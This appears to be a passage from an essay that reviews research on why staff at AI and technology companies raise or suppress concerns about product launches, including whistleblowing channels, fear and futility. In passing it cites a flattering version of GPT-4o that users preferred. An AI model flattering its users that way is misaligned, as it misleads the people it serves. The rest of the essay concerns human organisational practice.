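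NRC staff file only a handful of differing professional opinions in a typical year, so the procedure places little burden on the agency. The low number could mean that managers settle most disagreements earlier, or that staff are afraid to file. The agency forbids retaliation, but in an internal study in 2018, some employees who had raised differing views said they believed doing so had hurt their careers. An AI company that set up a similar panel would need to track its dissenters' pay and promotions for several years to find out which explanation was right.

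## What studies of employees show about speaking up

The small number of formal dissents at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is hard to interpret, as is silence before an AI launch. Researchers have tried to address this by asking employees confidentially what worried them, whom they told, and why they sometimes told nobody.

### Responsible-AI staff and the launch date

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the people with the most to tell.

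The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly until the interviewees' advice could delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money for extra tests, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to please investors. Teams often consulted the responsible-AI staff after training a model, shortly before releasing it, as Dan did when he gave Ruth five days. Staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences. One thought early involvement would remove most of the product teams' anger about reviews.

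Some product managers may not have known whom to consult. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Replies from six acquaintances are weak evidence about an industry, but if a review happens only when a product manager asks for it, the manager has to know that the reviewers exist.

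Because the staff had little authority, they relied on diplomacy. One looked for the most influential person on each product team. Another almost never said "ethics" or "fairness" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach suits a problem like Ruth's hostile emails, since customers don't want an assistant that gives away their bank statements. It would have worked badly against the flattering version of GPT-4o, because users preferred it.

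Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the relationships that these staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. OpenAI's transfer of its safety teams in 2026 probably disrupted some relationships too, even if it improved the teams' access to the builders.

### Having to prove the harm in money

The same intern worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that slowing users down would save more money than it lost, and he never saw strong enough evidence that it would. The GPT-4o testers faced a similar burden of proof when their unease conflicted with good user ratings.

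Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, heard much the same from 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most named a lack of suitable metrics as one of their biggest difficulties, and they were commonly judged on whether their work brought in revenue. Eleven did their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Several thought their own seniority was the only reason managers listened to them.

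Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were likely to favour such a power.

Giving every analyst a veto would block too many safe launches. Suppose 20 analysts review each launch and each wrongly objects to 2% of safe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, about a third of safe launches will draw at least one veto. Letting the analysts, as a group, require testing of the final version would cause far fewer needless delays.

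### Which objections succeed

Engineers outside responsible-AI teams also notice problems, as the billing engineer did with Ruth's assistant. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected 115 survey responses from software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They sought out people who had had ethical concerns about their work, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. It is more useful for comparing what happened to different concerns.

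Bugs were the easiest concerns to raise. One engineer reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes, and his colleagues, who were nervous after well-known accidents, investigated at once. Concerns about features were harder to raise. The same engineer worried that another program would round off map coordinates and wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested that it flag borderline properties for a further check, but the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An employee of a payday lender objected to the whole business and saw no point in telling the founders, because he would have been asking them to close it.

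AI analysts' objections differ in the same way. Dan can agree to Ruth's request for a better filter without giving up his launch, but if she asks him to remove payments, agreeing means losing a feature he wanted. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, objected to building the most advanced models at all. A company that handles the first kind of objection well may still have no good way to handle the others.

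Some engineers put pressure on their employers by withholding their work. One refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Others resigned, and their employers often hired a replacement and carried on. Resignation was more effective when the person was hard to replace. One interviewee thought managers would take a threat from a large group more seriously. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave, though they were demanding Sam Altman's return rather than a safer product.

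Debts, dependants and immigration status made it harder to object. Some workers in the United States on employer-sponsored visas who lose their jobs must find another quickly or leave the country. A few people also found it harder to raise concerns with a friendly boss, and one found it easier when he worked remotely and felt less attached to his manager. This is some evidence for the worry that Ruth would become less critical after six months beside Dan's engineers.

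### What has changed since these interviews

More companies now employ people specifically for this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies mostly described individual advocates who improvised. Those from 2023 onwards described more dedicated roles and routine tests, and some staff had documentation among their performance goals. The reviewers still found organisational support uneven.

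Several of the reviewers work for Microsoft, which has a stake in the review's conclusions. Of the studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there are many descriptions of what staff find difficult but very little evidence on which remedy works.

Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that positions such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance roles grew. These are shares, so the number of ethicists may have fallen much less. The shift could still affect launches. Someone who runs a required test is more likely to have a set place in the launch schedule than someone who asks whether the product is a good idea, but may have no reason to look for problems the test doesn't cover.

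Newer research helps explain how product teams leave analysts out. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers who used or built generative AI, then surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. One interviewee said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". Another trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool, because so many teams had to deal with it before it went to market. A product manager who thinks this way can exclude an analyst unintentionally by assuming that someone else has already consulted one.

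In the survey, 77% said they or their teams were unsure what responsible use of AI looked like, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. Only 14% had tried attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Many respondents worked in industries such as retail and manufacturing and may only have used a chatbot at work, so these figures don't describe OpenAI or Google.

Smith and colleagues also found that people who reported committed leaders had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of adopting each responsible practice. Most readers will think these odds describe a larger difference than they do. If 20% of people without committed leaders would run a particular test, 4.4 times the odds means that about 52% of people with committed leaders would. The same people reported both their leaders' commitment and their own practices, so someone who thinks well of her company may have overstated both.

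Engineers seem to see the risks even when they can't act on them. Over half of 421 software developers surveyed in 2024 said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on another interview study, in which engineers described safeguards they wanted but lacked the authority to introduce. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said that raising concerns hurt them professionally and that more intensive training for individual engineers would not help.

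### Trust in AI companies' own channels

Much less is known about staff at the leading AI companies. AIWI, the nonprofit that advises AI company staff, interviewed current and former insiders for its 2025 campaign to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies. It reported in *Call on AI Companies* that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said even asking about them felt uncomfortable. Another expected using them to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

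AIWI was campaigning for better channels and did not say how many people "many" referred to, so this is evidence that distrust exists but not of how widespread it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published or expanded their policies. A published policy would help the first employee, who could read it without asking anyone. The second employee would need evidence that people who had used the channel still got good projects and promotions.

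Better data may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers concerns people could raise, barriers to speaking up, and channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not plan to rank the companies. The lack of a ranking may make staff more willing to answer, but readers won't learn whether analysts at xAI are more afraid to speak up than those at Anthropic. People with a grievance and people who feel safe answering questions about their employer may also be more likely to take part.

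### Fear of punishment and the belief that it is useless

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for a 2003 study of silence at work. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Many worried about damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

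A sample of forty people is too small to show how common each reason for staying silent is elsewhere. But if AI analysts have similar reasons, a ban on retaliation will deal with only some of them. Even if the company forbids Dan to cut Ruth's bonus, she may still stay silent because she worries he will find her tiresome.

Employees who stay silent out of fear need different remedies from those who think speaking up is futile. If Ruth is afraid, the company can help by letting her report anonymously, having someone other than Dan decide her pay, and checking later whether people who objected missed promotions. If she has reported three problems and heard nothing, an anonymous hotline won't solve the problem, because the company can ignore anonymous reports too. She needs a written answer by a fixed date and examples of launches that changed because an analyst objected. A limited decision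 right would help even more, since Dan could no longer launch without dealing with her concern.

A company may have to both make analysts feel safe and convince them that reporting is useful. The Swiss university FHGR's *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (2021) states that potential whistleblowers use a reporting system only if they trust the contact person and think they can bring about change. Suppose 60% of analysts feel safe, 60% think a report would be useful, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Only 36% would then hold both beliefs and be willing to report. If 90% felt safe and nothing else changed, that share would rise only to 54%.

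People also stay silent because of beliefs they bring from earlier jobs. In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson described several unwritten rules that employees follow without checking whether they apply. People assume that they shouldn't criticise work the boss helped create, speak without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in public. They may also assume that speaking up harms a career. These beliefs helped explain silence even after the researchers accounted for differences in people's workplaces.

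Several of these rules appear in the history of the space shuttle. Rodney Rocha held back his email about Columbia because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command, and the Challenger engineers struggled because they couldn't put numbers on their concern. Asking a meeting whether anyone disagrees leaves all these rules in place. It would be better for a manager to ask each analyst privately beforehand, "What worries you most about this launch, even if you can't prove it?" The manager could then read the answers aloud without names, so that nobody has to be the first to contradict the boss.

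### Managers above the direct supervisor

Ruth could get along very well with the head of risk and still say nothing to the vice president. For a 2010 study, Detert and Linda Treviño interviewed 89 people at a large technology company and found that leaders two to five levels above an employee strongly affected whether speaking up seemed safe or worthwhile. Employees who rarely met these leaders still formed views of them, partly from other people's stories.

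This makes sense for launches because senior leaders control what Ruth wants changed. The head of risk may agree with her completely but be unable to move the launch date. If the vice president once humiliated an analyst for delaying a product, other staff may have heard about it the same day, and the head of risk can't undo that by being kind. Staff who are told to "get in line", as Google's reviewers were before the launch of Bard, learn more from that about whether objecting is worthwhile than they would from a written policy.

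The study is also a reason for caution about direct access to leadership. A short path to the chief executive bypasses managers who might block a concern, but makes analysts depend more on how one person reacts to bad news. A chief executive who wants to hear bad news could publicly thank analysts for delaying a launch, even if it later turns out to have been safe. If the chief executive thanks only the analysts who prove to be right, the others will wait until they are certain before raising a concern.

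Detert and Treviño relied on employees' accounts from one company, so their study can't show how much difference a new leader would make. But the company was in technology, and its staff were more like AI analysts than most workers are. A product manager whom Smith and colleagues interviewed similarly said that a leader who sets expectations of care "frees everyone else" to voice their worries.

### More reports and fewer lawsuits

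Companies that receive more internal reports seem to get into less legal trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to a summary by the anti-corruption research centre U4, companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 version of the research, companies whose staff used the system one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

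One explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before they grow. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare this to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. They argue that a high number of reports shows that management is trying to catch problems early, not necessarily that more is going wrong.

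But a well-run company may both welcome reports and break fewer laws, even if the reports prevent very little. According to an article on the research hosted by NAVEX Global (2018), companies whose staff used their reporting systems more were typically older and more profitable, which is a sign of such differences. NAVEX supplied the data and sells reporting systems, including the service that Anthropic uses, so it benefits if readers conclude that reporting cuts legal costs. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a company shouldn't expect to cut its legal costs by a fifth just by persuading staff to file more reports.

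The result also applies poorly to launch decisions. Many reports in such systems concern theft, harassment, financial manipulation and similar matters, where an investigator can often find out what happened. Ruth's report would be a forecast about a product that nobody has used yet. Lawsuits and fines are a weak measure of whether the company was right to ignore her, because much of the harm from AI is hard to trace to one launch, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that didn't happen.

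### A channel with no reports

Many leadership teams have told compliance officers that they want zero reports, according to the article on NAVEX's site. A company can easily get zero reports by not telling employees about the reporting channel or by making them uncomfortable using it. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* adds that a low number may mean employees think reporting is futile.

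Suppose a company's analysts have ten serious concerns in a year, but they distrust the reporting channel so much that each concern has only a 5% chance of being reported through it. The channel would then have about a 60% chance of receiving nothing all year. The board would also see no reports if the analysts had no concerns, or if they had settled all of them by talking to engineers.

A board could distinguish these cases with a short anonymous survey asking analysts whether they had a serious concern about a launch in the past year, whether they told anyone who could act on it, and what happened. If 11 of 12 analysts with concerns settled them with the product team, an empty reporting channel is a good sign. But if 10 of the 12 told nobody, the company has a problem that the board would miss by counting reports.

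Publishing figures on internal reports would help outsiders as well. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a proposal for AI companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and how the companies resolve the alerts. OpenAI had not committed to this when the article appeared. Such figures would be easier to interpret alongside survey results, because a small team may file very few reports. The companies in Stubben and Welch's data averaged almost 2,000 reports each, but a team of 50 analysts might file two, and an increase from two to four could easily be chance.

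### Specialists with shares and outside offers

Most of this research covers people who could less easily afford to lose their jobs than a senior AI researcher could. Some engineers told Widder and colleagues that they feared losing their jobs because they had families to support. A large salary and a standing offer from a rival should reduce that fear, but they don't remove the visa problem, and there are only a few leading AI companies. One person in Widder's study raised a concern while working in the aid sector, and a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. A safety researcher known for leaking or for delaying launches might worry that their career in AI would be over too.

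Employees who own shares have another reason to stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that employees may censor themselves when everyone gains from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. Suppose Ruth, a risk analyst, and 50 colleagues each hold $1 million in shares. If her objection lowers the price by 2%, each of them loses $20,000. She may be willing to accept her own loss but find it harder to face 50 colleagues who had no say in theirs. Paying analysts in cash instead of shares would remove Ruth's loss, but her colleagues would still lose money and resent it.

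Outside offers can also weaken dissent inside a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation loses its most forceful critics. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage could both leave OpenAI and continue their work elsewhere, but the colleagues who stayed lost two senior people who might have objected to the next launch. A specialist whom the company can't easily replace has more leverage than most engineers, but she loses it when she leaves.

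The findings on futility probably apply best to AI companies, because an analyst's high salary or other job offers don't make a vice president more likely to change his mind. Fear still matters. Tomek Korbak and two other researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that their former coworkers were afraid to speak, and those coworkers were presumably well paid. But a company that has already banned retaliation would probably learn more from its analysts by answering every serious concern in writing before the launch than by promising again not to punish them.
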